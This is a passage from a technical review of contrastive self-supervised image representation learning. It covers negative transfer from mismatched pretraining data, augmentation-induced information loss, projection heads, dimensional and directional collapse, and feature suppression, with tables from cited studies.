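MoCE gained 2.45 points on average. It improved results on aircraft and cars but slightly worsened them on Caltech-101, a broad set of object categories. The larger autoencoder closed most of the gap on CIFAR-100 but less than a third of it on aircraft and cars. Limited capacity therefore seems to be part of the problem, but doubling capacity did not make up for poorly matched data.

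### Mixing in images from other domains

Splitting ImageNet changes the amount of data as well as its content. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues held the amount fixed by pretraining separate SimCLR models on one million images each from ImageNet, iNat21 (plant and animal species), Places365 (scenes) and GLC20 (aerial and satellite images). Linear probes always did best when the pretraining and test images came from the same dataset. On iNat21, they reached 49.3% accuracy after pretraining on iNat21 itself, 37.3% after ImageNet and 18.7% after GLC20.

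They then pooled 250,000 images from each dataset and compared the result with pretraining on the test domain alone.

| Pretraining images | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 from the test domain | 45.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% |
| 250,000 from each of the four domains | 41.0% | 57.4% | 48.2% |
| 1 million from the test domain | 49.3% | 64.4% | 50.1% |

The pretraining sets in the first two rows contain the same number of related images. Adding 750,000 images from other domains lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on iNat21 and 3.4 on ImageNet, but barely changed it on Places365. Adding 750,000 related images raised accuracy on all three. In a smaller mix, ImageNet photographs slightly improved accuracy on Places365, so images from another dataset can help when the two datasets overlap.

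Cole and colleagues suggest a cause other than capacity. A contrastive network is trained to tell images apart, and a satellite image is easy to tell from a photograph of a beetle. Diverse data may therefore make pretraining so easy that the network can do it without learning the finer features. This may partly explain why SimCLR did worse with unrelated images, but it can't be the full explanation, because SimSiam and masked autoencoders also did worse and neither uses negatives.

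In *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Models*, Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested tasks beyond classification. They used two methods, MoCo v2 and SwAV, to pretrain encoders on ImageNet, Places365, Kinetics400 (videos of human actions) and Taskonomy (indoor scenes), with 1.3 million images from each, then froze the encoders. They paired each dataset with a similar task: object classification for ImageNet, scene classification for Places365, action prediction for Kinetics400 and depth estimation for Taskonomy. On each task, the best encoder was one pretrained on the matching dataset.

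The match between pretraining data and task was not the only influence on the ranking, since the choice between MoCo v2 and SwAV also affected the scores. Kotar and colleagues also pretrained on a mixture containing a quarter of each dataset, which did not produce an encoder that excelled at every task. But the mixture had only a quarter as many related images as the matching dataset, so its lower scores don't show that the unrelated images did harm. The pooling experiment by Cole and colleagues is better evidence on that point.

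### Why a universal encoder can need more labels

An encoder that serves many tasks can do worse on a particular task even if it contains everything that task needs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain how in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*. Universality is a representation's usefulness for many tasks, and label efficiency is how well a classifier can learn from it with few labels.

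In their model, a set of hidden features generates each input. Contrastive learning discards the features that augmentation alters, and the rest matter for the tasks. Each of the T tasks depends on r features, of which s are common to all the tasks and r − s are unique to that task. The input, the encoder and the labels are all linear in the hidden features. The squared weights that the encoder gives to the features can add up to at most r, which is just enough to give one task's features full weight.

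Pretraining on data from the target task alone gives each of its r features a weight of 1. Pretraining on an even mixture of all T tasks gives the shared features a squared weight α and the private ones a squared weight β, where

$$\beta = \min\left(1, \frac{r - \alpha s}{T(r-s)}\right)$$

Suppose there are four tasks, each using 20 features, 10 of which all four share. The shared features keep their full weight (α = 1) and use 10 units of the budget. The other 10 units are split evenly among 40 private features, so each has a squared weight of 1/4 and a weight of 1/2. A linear probe can still use the target task's private features, but it needs coefficients twice as large, which are harder to estimate reliably with few labels.

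When half of the features are shared and the shared and private features matter equally to the label, Shi and colleagues show that the error with m labels is at most of order √(r/m) after specialised pretraining and √(Tr/m) after mixed pretraining. The number of labels must therefore grow in proportion to T to keep the second bound constant as tasks are added. Because these are upper bounds, they show how mixing could increase the number of labels needed but don't prove that it always does. On tasks other than the one it was trained for, the specialised encoder provides only the shared features, so some error can remain however many labels there are.

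In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues pretrained MoCo v2 on CINIC-10, a dataset much like CIFAR-10. They then added house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small ImageNet photographs (ImageNet32), in that order, and retrained the model from scratch after each addition. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all of its training labels.

| Pretraining data | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
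|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 88.4% | 93.6% |
| + SVHN | 85.2% | 93.4% |
| + GTSRB | 82.1% | 93.4% |
| + ImageNet32 | 75.6% | 92.9% |

Linear probe accuracy fell by almost 13 points, while average accuracy across the pretraining datasets rose by only about two. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell by only 0.7 points. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning can strengthen features that pretraining left weak. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training labels, and fine-tuning might recover less accuracy with a few hundred.

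Shi and colleagues also added a contrastive loss on the target images during fine-tuning. This raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row, but the most diverse pretraining still gave the lowest accuracy.

### When pretraining loses to training from scratch

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) shows exactly when it is better to skip pretraining in a simple case, which none of these comparisons does. The source task is to predict y = β_s·x, and the target task is to predict y = β_t·x plus noise of variance σ². β_s and β_t are unit vectors with an angle θ between them. The source data are unlimited, but there are only n target examples in d dimensions, and γ = n/d.

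The network has several layers but no nonlinear steps. When it starts from very small weights, pretraining reduces all its hidden features to a single direction, β_s. A classifier or regression on the frozen features can then use only the part of the target that lies along β_s. When n and d are large, the expected errors are

$$E_{\text{frozen}} = \sin^2\theta, \qquad E_{\text{scratch}} = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma + \dfrac{\gamma\sigma^2}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

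More target data can't reduce sin²θ, because the features lack directions that the task needs. Training from scratch has no such lower limit on its error. With fewer examples than dimensions, its error includes 1 − γ for the directions that the examples don't cover, plus a term for noise.

Fine-tuning starts at β_s and changes it only in directions that the examples cover. For γ below 1, its error is E_scratch + (1 − γ)(1 − 2cos θ). It therefore has lower error than training from scratch when cos θ is above 1/2, which is when β_s is closer to the target than zero is. For γ above 1, the examples determine the answer, so the starting point makes no difference.

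For example, with 500 dimensions, cos θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, frozen features capture cos²θ, or 36%, of the target, so their error can't fall below 0.64. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 1.

| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen features | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

With 100 examples, pretraining helps whether the features are frozen or fine-tuned. Beyond about 193 examples, frozen features do worse than training from scratch, but fine-tuning still helps at 250. If cos θ were 0.4, fine-tuning would also hurt at 250 examples, with an error of 0.64 compared with 0.54 from scratch.

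Without noise, and for γ below 1, frozen features lose once γ, the number of examples per dimension, exceeds cos²θ, the share of the target that the features capture. Extra labels can therefore turn a useful encoder into a harmful one.

There is an exception when n is close to d, because training from scratch then becomes so unstable that even useless features look helpful by comparison. Tahir and colleagues show in simulations that regularising the from-scratch baseline removes this effect, which is another reason to tune that baseline carefully.

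The exact thresholds don't carry over to self-supervised encoders, because the model pretrains on labels and ends up with one feature, while these encoders keep many. The general pattern may still hold. Tahir and colleagues found a similar boundary in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer when the target task used features missing from the source task. They removed the negative transfer in these networks by tuning pretraining so that the features only partly adapted to the source task.

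### Two recent remedies

If the pretrained encoder lacks features the task needs, one solution is to learn them from the target data. In *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) introduce REFINE, a method that freezes the pretrained encoder and trains a small second encoder beside it on the target task. A classifier receives both sets of features. When the pretrained features are good, the second encoder only has to add what they lack, but it can learn the task alone if they are useless.

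Xu and colleagues prove that, for regression with smooth target functions, REFINE's worst-case error shrinks at least as fast as that of a network trained from scratch as target examples accumulate, apart from logarithmic factors. This result concerns the rate of improvement, so REFINE can still do worse on a particular dataset, as the first row below shows.

| Source and target | From scratch | Linear probe | REFINE |
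|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 (similar photographs) | 48.7% | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| Book reviews to kitchen-product reviews | 71.7% | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of pretraining labels scrambled | 56.6% | 19.5% | 56.6% |

REFINE avoided the linear probe's large drops in accuracy, but when the pretrained features were poor it did little more than match the baseline of training from scratch. That baseline does seem to have been trained from scratch, since its accuracy hardly changes when the pretraining labels are scrambled, although the paper in one place describes it as reusing pretrained features.

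Scrambled labels can only damage an encoder that learns from labels, so that test provides little evidence about self-supervision. A test with scGPT is more relevant because this large model learned from gene activity in separated cells, without labels for cell location. Xu and colleagues used it to identify regions of a human lymph node. With 1,000 labelled cells, simple classifiers on scGPT's frozen features had F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.29. A small graph network trained from scratch scored about 0.47, and REFINE about 0.52. The small network also received each cell's position, which was not in scGPT's training data. The frozen features scored lower partly because they lacked this important input, so this isn't a clean test of unrelated pretraining data.

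Another remedy is to change pretraining itself. In *Exploring Transferability of Self-Supervised Learning by Task Conflict Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each training batch into groups and treat each group as a separate task. In a trial with SimCLR and two groups, the benefit varied by almost three points across five runs, and some runs did worse than ordinary SimCLR. The researchers compared the two groups' gradients, the directions in which each group would change the weights. The gradients often opposed each other, but less so in the best run than in the worst.

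The TC² method tries to remove this conflict. One small network finds a set of factors that can rebuild the features of the whole batch. Another gives each image a weight for each factor, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so each image keeps only the factors that seem relevant to its group. Training alternates between these two networks and the encoder, fitting on some views of the images and checking on others.

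TC² improved every method that Guo and colleagues tested on PACS, a set of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings. SimCLR's average rose from 83.3% to 86.2% and the masked autoencoder's from 84.3% to 86.8%. SimCLR gained four points on paintings, the only style left out of pretraining. TC² also improved object detection and most video-tracking scores. But the groups are equal parts of the same batch, so they don't represent unrelated datasets, and the main results don't include a network trained from scratch. These experiments therefore don't show that TC² protects against unrelated data, though it may be a better way to pretrain.

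### Larger models and datasets

In the model by Shi and colleagues, a large enough encoder would solve the problem because its budget would cover every task's features at full weight, so mixing the data would no longer weaken any of them. But the budget has to grow with the variety of the data, and larger datasets tend to be more varied.

In experiments so far, larger networks have helped but have not removed the effect. Doubling the masked autoencoder's parameters gained about one point, against MoCE's 2.45. A SimSiam network as large as the whole SDR network reached 73.5%, compared with 75.3% for an SDR sub-network less than half its size. When Liu and colleagues repeated the ImageNet split with ViT-L, a much larger transformer, pretraining on the half with inanimate objects still worked better for aircraft, cars, textures and scenes, while the other half worked better for flowers, food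 and pets. MoCE's average gain with ViT-L was 2.9 points, slightly more than with the smaller network.

The ViT-L pretrained on plants and animals averaged 84.5% over the 11 tasks, about a point below the one pretrained on the full dataset. The full dataset was therefore the better choice of the two for someone who doesn't yet know the downstream task.

Adding more pretraining data from the test domain brings diminishing returns. Cole and colleagues found that going from 500,000 to one million such images typically added only one or two points. They caution that this pattern may change with much larger models and datasets, and scGPT's poor result doesn't settle whether it does, because scGPT was missing an input. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would pretrain a current large encoder with and without the unrelated data, then compare both versions with a well-tuned network trained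 from scratch.

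## Information lost through augmentations and the projection head

Even when the pretraining images suit the downstream task, the encoder can fail to encode information the task needs. If the augmentations randomly change an image's colours, a contrastive network can lower its loss by becoming insensitive to colour. Its features may then be of little use for telling a yellow flower from a purple one of the same shape.

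### The multi-view assumption

Contrastive learning relies on the multi-view assumption, which holds that both views contain everything a downstream task needs. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, express it using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the input, S the other view and T the information that the task needs, such as the label. The assumption is that

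$$I(X;T \mid S) \le \epsilon_{\text{info}}$$

for some small ε_info. The left-hand side is how much X adds to our knowledge of T if we already have S. Tsai and colleagues prove that a representation Z with as much information about S as possible satisfies

$$I(Z;T) \ge I(X;T) - \epsilon_{\text{info}}$$

Suppose there are four equally common flower species, one for each combination of two petal shapes and two colours. A photograph identifies the species, so it contains 2 bits of information about the label. If the augmentation scrambles colour, the other view reveals only the shape, and ε_info is 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees only 1 bit, which is enough to narrow the choice to two species but not to tell them apart. An encoder that keeps only what the two views share gets exactly this minimum, though one that also keeps other information may do better.

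Tsai and colleagues consider the assumption mild because augmentations usually change an image's style but not its content. They also give cases where it fails, such as noise so heavy that it hides the object. Which properties count as style depends on the task. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), calls the assumption highly constrained and warns that removing information the views don't share can hurt performance. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still derives a training loss from the assumption, but treats it as an idealisation.

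### Why colour changes help some tasks and hurt others

The usual colour augmentation, colour jitter, randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, explain that without large colour changes, a network could match two views by colour alone and learn little about shape or texture. The resulting insensitivity to colour suits car recognition, since the same model comes in many colours, but not the recognition of birds, flowers and vegetables, where colour helps to identify the class.

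Zini and colleagues replaced colour jitter with realistic changes in lighting. Their program picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin and relights the photograph with the colour of light that a glowing body emits at that temperature. The network can then learn to ignore warm or cool lighting without ignoring the colours of objects. In tests under different lighting, its accuracy stayed nearly constant from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin, while a network pretrained with ordinary colour jitter became less accurate as the light moved away from white.

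Combining the features of the two networks improved accuracy by more than 5% on several tasks. The combined features are twice as long, which may account for part of the gain.

### Spatial and appearance augmentations

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) measured how augmentations affect what an encoder learns. They pretrained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with MoCo v2, changing only the augmentations. The Spatial model used random crops and flips, the Appearance model used colour jitter, greyscale and blur, and the Default model used all five.

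To measure invariance, they altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the cosine similarity between each photograph's features before and after. A value near 1 means the features barely changed. After a change of hue, the similarity was 0.99 for the Appearance model, 0.93 for Default and 0.42 for Spatial. After a rotation, it was 0.09 for Appearance, 0.45 for Default and 0.70 for Spatial, although none of the models had trained on rotated images.

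The pattern mostly carried over to real changes. Across photographs of an object from different angles, the Spatial model's similarity was 0.88 and the Appearance model's was 0.64. When the colour of the lighting on textured materials changed, the Spatial model's similarity was 0.78 and the Appearance model's was 0.99. However, moving a spotlight affected the Spatial model less than the Appearance model, perhaps because the spotlight hides parts of the object much as a crop does.

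Features with low sensitivity to colour still contained colour information. Ericsson and Gouk also predicted properties of computer-generated scenes from the frozen features and scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation they explained. For an object's colour, R² was 0.93 with the Spatial model and 0.56 with the Appearance model. For the background colour, the Appearance model still reached 0.88.

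The next table shows how well simple classifiers and regressions worked on the frozen features. The last three tasks, which involve locating points on a face or body, are again scored by R².

| Task | Random weights | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Caltech-101 | 25% | 87% | 65% | 57% |
| Flowers | 21% | 83% | 74% | 20% |
| Face points, 300W | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
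| Face points, CelebA | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Body pose | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

On flowers, the Appearance model was no better than an untrained network. On 300W, the Spatial model was worse than an untrained network, which counts as negative transfer for frozen features. The Default model scored well below the Appearance model on 300W, so the usual augmentations don't suit every task.

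Colour jitter alone can't explain the flower result. The Default model used the same colour changes as the Appearance model and scored 83%, nine points more than the Spatial model, which used none. The Appearance model trained without crops, so it could match two views by the layout of the whole picture and may have learned little about petals.

Joining the features of all three models gave an average score of 0.71 over the six tasks, against 0.67 for the Default model alone. Joining three separately trained Default models gave 0.69, so about half of the gain could come from having more features. The rest came mainly from 300W, where the original three models scored 0.65 when joined and the three Default models scored 0.52.

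In *The Geometry of Self-supervised Learning Models and its Impact on Transfer Learning* (2022), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for similar links in 14 published models. They computed 26 geometric measures, including sensitivity to crops, colour jitter and rotation, and found that they predicted transfer on most tasks. Because there were more measures than models, some of the links could be due to chance.

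### Separate embedding spaces

Someone who pretrains a general encoder may not know which properties later tasks will need. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces LooC, a method intended to preserve them all. It trains one encoder with several projection heads, each with its own embedding space.

Suppose the augmentations are rotation and colour jitter. For each view, the program makes three more views of the same image: one with a new rotation and new colours, one with the same rotation but new colours, and one with the same colours but a new rotation. The three heads have different positive pairs:

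- The fully invariant head matches the original view to the one with a new rotation and new colours.
- The rotation-sensitive head matches it to the view with the same rotation, and treats the other two as negatives.
- The colour-sensitive head matches it to the view with the same colours, and again treats the other two as negatives.

All three heads use the same encoder, so the encoder needs to keep both rotation and colour to lower the combined loss.

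Xiao and colleagues pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained linear probes to recognise the object in a photograph and to identify which of four possible rotations the photograph had.

| Pretraining | Rotation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo, no rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo, independent rotations | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, same rotation for both views | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC, with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

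Adding rotation to MoCo's augmentations lowered its score on the rotation task by almost 18 points, a drop that LooC avoided. Giving both views the same rotation barely helped MoCo, even though the views then shared the information the task needed. The multi-view assumption can therefore hold even when the network doesn't learn everything the views share.

On iNaturalist, a dataset of 1,010 species, LooC with colour and rotation scored 44.0%, compared with 36.2% for MoCo with colour alone. On birds, the scores were 39.6% and 36.7%. When both methods used colour, rotation and texture changes, the gap on iNaturalist was smaller, with LooC at 41.7% and MoCo at 39.5%. With five labelled examples per class, both scored 72.1% on flowers. The separate spaces preserved information about rotation, but much of the gain in species classification came from using more augmentations.

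Later methods use the same idea in other ways. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) trains separate spaces for music. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the usual loss on the final embedding and adds a term that encourages intermediate-layer features to change predictably with the input.

### Dimensional collapse

In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that its 128-dimensional embeddings barely varied between images in several directions, which is called dimensional collapse. This can happen even though the contrastive loss pushes negatives apart, because negatives can move apart without using every dimension.

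Jing and colleagues explain one cause with a linear network that has a single layer, **z** = W**x**. They leave out the scaling to length one and assume very small training steps. Under the InfoNCE loss, the weights then change according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)$$

Here Σ₀ measures how much different images vary in each direction, and Σ₁ measures how much augmentation moves a single image. Both are covariance matrices weighted by the softmax shares in the loss. The weight grows in directions where images vary more than augmentation moves them, and shrinks exponentially where augmentation moves them more.

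As an example, take inputs with just two independent features, shape and colour, and keep both matrices fixed. Both weights start at 0.1.

| Feature | Variance between images | Variance from augmentation | Difference | Weight at time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.02 |

The embeddings started with two usable dimensions and now lie almost on a line. Colour might have identified a flower, but it has nearly vanished from the embeddings because the augmentation changed it more than it differed between images.

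Weaker augmentation would stop colour's weight from shrinking, but in a network with more layers it can still end up far smaller than shape's. Suppose the augmentation variance for colour falls to 0.1, so that the difference is +0.4. With one layer, both weights grow, and colour's weight is 0.71 when shape's reaches 5.

In a two-layer linear network, each layer's weight for a feature grows faster when the other layer's weight for that feature is large. This gives a growing advantage to whichever feature is ahead. If the two layers start with equal, aligned weights, the combined weight p of a feature follows

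$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\delta p^2$$

where δ is the difference between the two variances. Starting again from 0.1, colour's combined weight is only 0.20 when shape's reaches 5. Jing and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations of a two-layer network, where the smallest weights stayed far behind the others.

These results are for linear networks. In a nonlinear network, whether an augmentation is too strong depends on its variance and on other factors, including how much the network can learn.

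The projection head changes where the collapse occurs. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a head, the representation itself collapsed. With a head, it did not. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* describes the same pattern across methods, with varying degrees of collapse after the head but none before it. Jing and colleagues compared several heads by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet:

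| Projection head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, orthogonal | 52.2% |
| Linear, trained freely | 61.1% |
| Fixed, passing on only part of the representation | 62.7% |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 66.5% |

An orthogonal head preserves lengths and angles, so it can't shrink some directions more than others. It helped very little. The fixed head sends only some of the representation's numbers to the loss, yet it beat the trained linear head. Both results suggest that a head helps by letting the embedding collapse instead of the representation. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear head works best.

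### Why the representation transfers better than the embedding

The contrastive loss compares embeddings, so it pushes first on the head's output to remove the effects of augmentation. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, gives the example of classifying cat breeds by coat colour. Without a head, colour jitter would push the encoder to become insensitive to colour. A head can remove colour from the embedding while the encoder keeps it.

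*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a good head filters out information that the contrastive objective doesn't need. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) offers another explanation, based on contrastive training with labels. Removing the head lowered scores by more than two points on most of the paper's datasets, perhaps because 128 dimensions are easier to organise than 2,048.

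If the head discards information, we still need to know why the encoder keeps it. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, answer this with a two-layer linear model, in which the first layer is the encoder and the second is the head. Each input feature i is either +φᵢ or −φᵢ. Augmentation randomises the sign with probability αᵢ, then adds noise of variance σ². Xue and colleagues use a simpler contrastive loss than InfoNCE and define

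$$\gamma_i = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\alpha_i)\phi_i}{\phi_i^2+\sigma^2}}$$

After training, each feature the network has room for gets a weight of γᵢ in the representation and γᵢ² in the embedding. Training tends to balance the two layers so that both apply the same weight, and applying it twice exaggerates the differences in weight between features.

Suppose shape and colour both have strength 1, there is no noise, and augmentation doesn't change shape but randomises colour 75% of the time. Shape then has a weight of 1 in both the representation and the embedding, while colour has a weight of 0.5 in the representation and 0.25 in the embedding. A linear probe usually needs more labels when the feature it predicts has a low weight, as in Shi and colleagues' model of mixed pretraining data, so the representation suits a colour task better than the embedding.

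The formula also gives low weights to features that are very weak or very strong in the pretraining data. The representation is better than the embedding when the feature a task needs has too little weight, whatever the reason. The embedding can be better when that feature already has more weight than the others, because the head increases the difference.

If augmentation always randomises a feature, a linear network gives it no weight in either layer. Xue and colleagues prove that a nonlinear network can still keep the feature in its representation if the initial weights meet certain conditions. Once the head blocks the feature, the loss no longer pushes the encoder to remove it.

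They tested these predictions by adding handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs and pretraining a ResNet-18 with SimCLR. The downstream task was to recognise the digits without the photographs. During pretraining, they removed the digit from one of the two views with a chosen probability. The more often they removed it, the more the representation outperformed the embedding.

They then kept the digit in both views and varied how strongly it showed. The representation's accuracy barely changed, while the embedding's rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. Strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, removed the representation's advantage over the embedding and could reverse it. This also fits the theory, because weight decay erases features that do not help lower the loss.

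In another test, Xue and colleagues replaced the trained head with a fixed one that divides successive numbers in the representation by increasing powers of a constant. Digit accuracy was 77.0% without a head and 97.3% with either type of head, so unequal weighting can account for the whole benefit here. It accounted for less of the benefit when they trained on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories with a supervised contrastive loss and tested on its 100 fine ones. Accuracy on the fine categories was 21.8% without a head, 30.2% with the fixed head and 36.0% with the trained one.

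A head can also hurt when the downstream task would benefit from invariance. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise handwritten digits across domains that differed in colour. Adding a head lowered accuracy on both familiar and new domains, and made it easier for a classifier to identify the domain from the encoder's output. The paper suggests that the head learned to remove colour, so discarding the head also discarded the useful invariance. It cautions that the result may not hold for real images, where domains differ in more complicated ways.

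### Which variance matters with few labels

A representation that keeps more information also keeps variation that a given task doesn't need. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that much of this variation does little harm. What matters most is how widely each class spreads along the line that joins its centre to the centre of another class. For classes i and j, they measure this by

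$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_i u}{d^2}$$

where d is the distance between the two centres, u is the direction from one to the other, and Σᵢ is the covariance of class i. Small values mean that the class is narrow in the direction that separates it from the other class. Luthra and colleagues call this directional collapse. Unlike dimensional collapse, it helps the task because it leaves the class centres apart.

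Suppose the centres of two flower species are 4 units apart. Each species has a variance of 1 along the line between them, and its variances in all other directions add up to 36. If we know the centres exactly and assign each flower to the nearer one, variation at right angles to the line can't cause a mistake. The directional measure excludes that variation and equals 1/16. A measure that adds the total variances of both classes includes it and equals 74/16, or about 4.6, which makes the classes look heavily mixed.

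Luthra and colleagues prove that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the error in this case is at most four times the directional measure, which gives a bound of 25% here. For a normal distribution, the error would be about 2%. With m labelled examples per class, the centres have to be estimated, and higher total variance makes the estimates less accurate. That part of the error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, so variation in other directions matters most when there are very few labels.

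During 1,000 epochs of pretraining on Mini-ImageNet, the directional measure for SimCLR, VICReg, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.125. The total measure fell only modestly and sometimes rose temporarily. At the final directional values, the simple error bound for two classes and many labels ranges from about 12.5% to 50%, and a 50% bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

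Luthra and colleagues also tested existing pretrained encoders on pairs of Mini-ImageNet classes. With a moderate number of labels, their full bound fell below 50% and followed the measured error closely. An earlier bound stayed above 50%, so it gave no useful guarantee.

The same geometry helps one encoder serve several tasks. If two sets of labels are independent and the directional measure is small for both, the directions that separate their classes must be nearly perpendicular. In generated images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the directions for different properties became closer to perpendicular during pretraining. A classifier can then identify shape with little interference from colour, even though the representation contains both.

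The Mini-ImageNet tests used object classes, which suit the standard augmentations, so they don't show whether directional collapse also occurs for a task that depends on colour. Colour jitter might reduce the spread within yellow and purple flowers, but it could also bring their centres together, so the ratio might not improve. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that if a single augmented view isn't enough to predict a label perfectly, a representation that removes nearly all the variation from augmentation can't arrange the images perfectly for that label. But if a representation keeps too much of this variation, differences between views of one image can obscure the differences between images.

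## How easy features suppress harder ones

Colour jitter can leave an encoder with less information about colour, but without it a contrastive network can match views by colour alone and learn little about the objects. This is an example of feature suppression, in which the network learns some of the predictive features that the two views share and ignores others, usually the harder ones.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) strictly defines an encoder as suppressing a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and as distinguishing the feature if embeddings for different values always lie in separate regions of the sphere. If an encoder suppresses shape, no classifier using its embeddings can tell circles from squares better than chance. Most experimental results fall between these two extremes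 and are measured with a linear probe. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) defines suppression as missing any feature on a list of targets, so the same representation can count as suppressing features under one list but not another.

Suppression can occur without dimensional collapse, because an encoder can fill every dimension with information about colour.

### Why a low loss leaves little to learn

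Under InfoNCE, the pull between a view and its positive partner is proportional to one minus the partner's softmax share. Suppose colour alone brings that share to 98%. The pull is then 2% of its maximum, and learning shape as well could lower the loss by at most −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. If colour brought the share only to 60%, the pull would be 20 times as strong, and learning shape could lower the loss by up to 0.51.

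In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues built a dataset that controls how much information an easy feature carries. They drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary and added each binary digit as an extra channel with the same value at every pixel. The augmentations change only the colour channels, so both views of an image carry the same integer, which is unrelated to what the image shows.

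An n-bit code has 2ⁿ possible values, so a batch of 1,024 images needs at least 10 bits to give every image its own code. Because the codes are random, some images will still share a code at 10 bits. At 19 bits, we would expect about one matching pair in the batch.

The next table gives the loss for an idealised encoder that uses only the bits. The calculation assumes views with different codes are so far apart that they add nothing to the softmax sum. If an image shares its code with k others, each of its views has a partner that ties with the 2k views of those other images, so the loss is ln(1 + 2k).

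| Random bits | Other images with the same code, on average | Average loss from the bits alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.16 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At 15 bits, everything in the photograph together could lower the loss by only 0.03. A larger batch would produce more ties and restore some of the pressure to learn the photograph's features, but the batch must double with each extra bit, so 30 bits would require more than a billion images.

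### Experiments with competing features

The experiments broadly matched this arithmetic. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy dropped quickly once Chen and colleagues added a few bits. The effect was just as severe on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely. Changing the batch size, storing extra negatives in memory or using another contrastive loss did not prevent the effect. BYOL was also affected in preliminary tests, so the problem isn't limited to methods that use negatives. A variational autoencoder, which has to rebuild the image, was barely affected.

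A second dataset is a little closer to real images than the random channels are. Chen and colleagues overlaid each ImageNet photograph with nine copies of a handwritten digit and varied the number of distinct digit images, up to 60,000. With 60,000, the digit carries almost 16 bits of information about which photograph it was paired with. As the number rose, a linear probe on the self-supervised features became better at reading the digits and much worse at recognising the objects. A ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet labels recognised the objects about equally well throughout, so the drop wasn't simply due to the digits covering the objects.

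The third dataset has two digits on a blank canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The table shows how well a linear probe identified the small digit. An untrained network scored about 16.5%.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 97.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
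| 50 pixels | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 88.5% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 39.9% | 20.3% | 99.0% |

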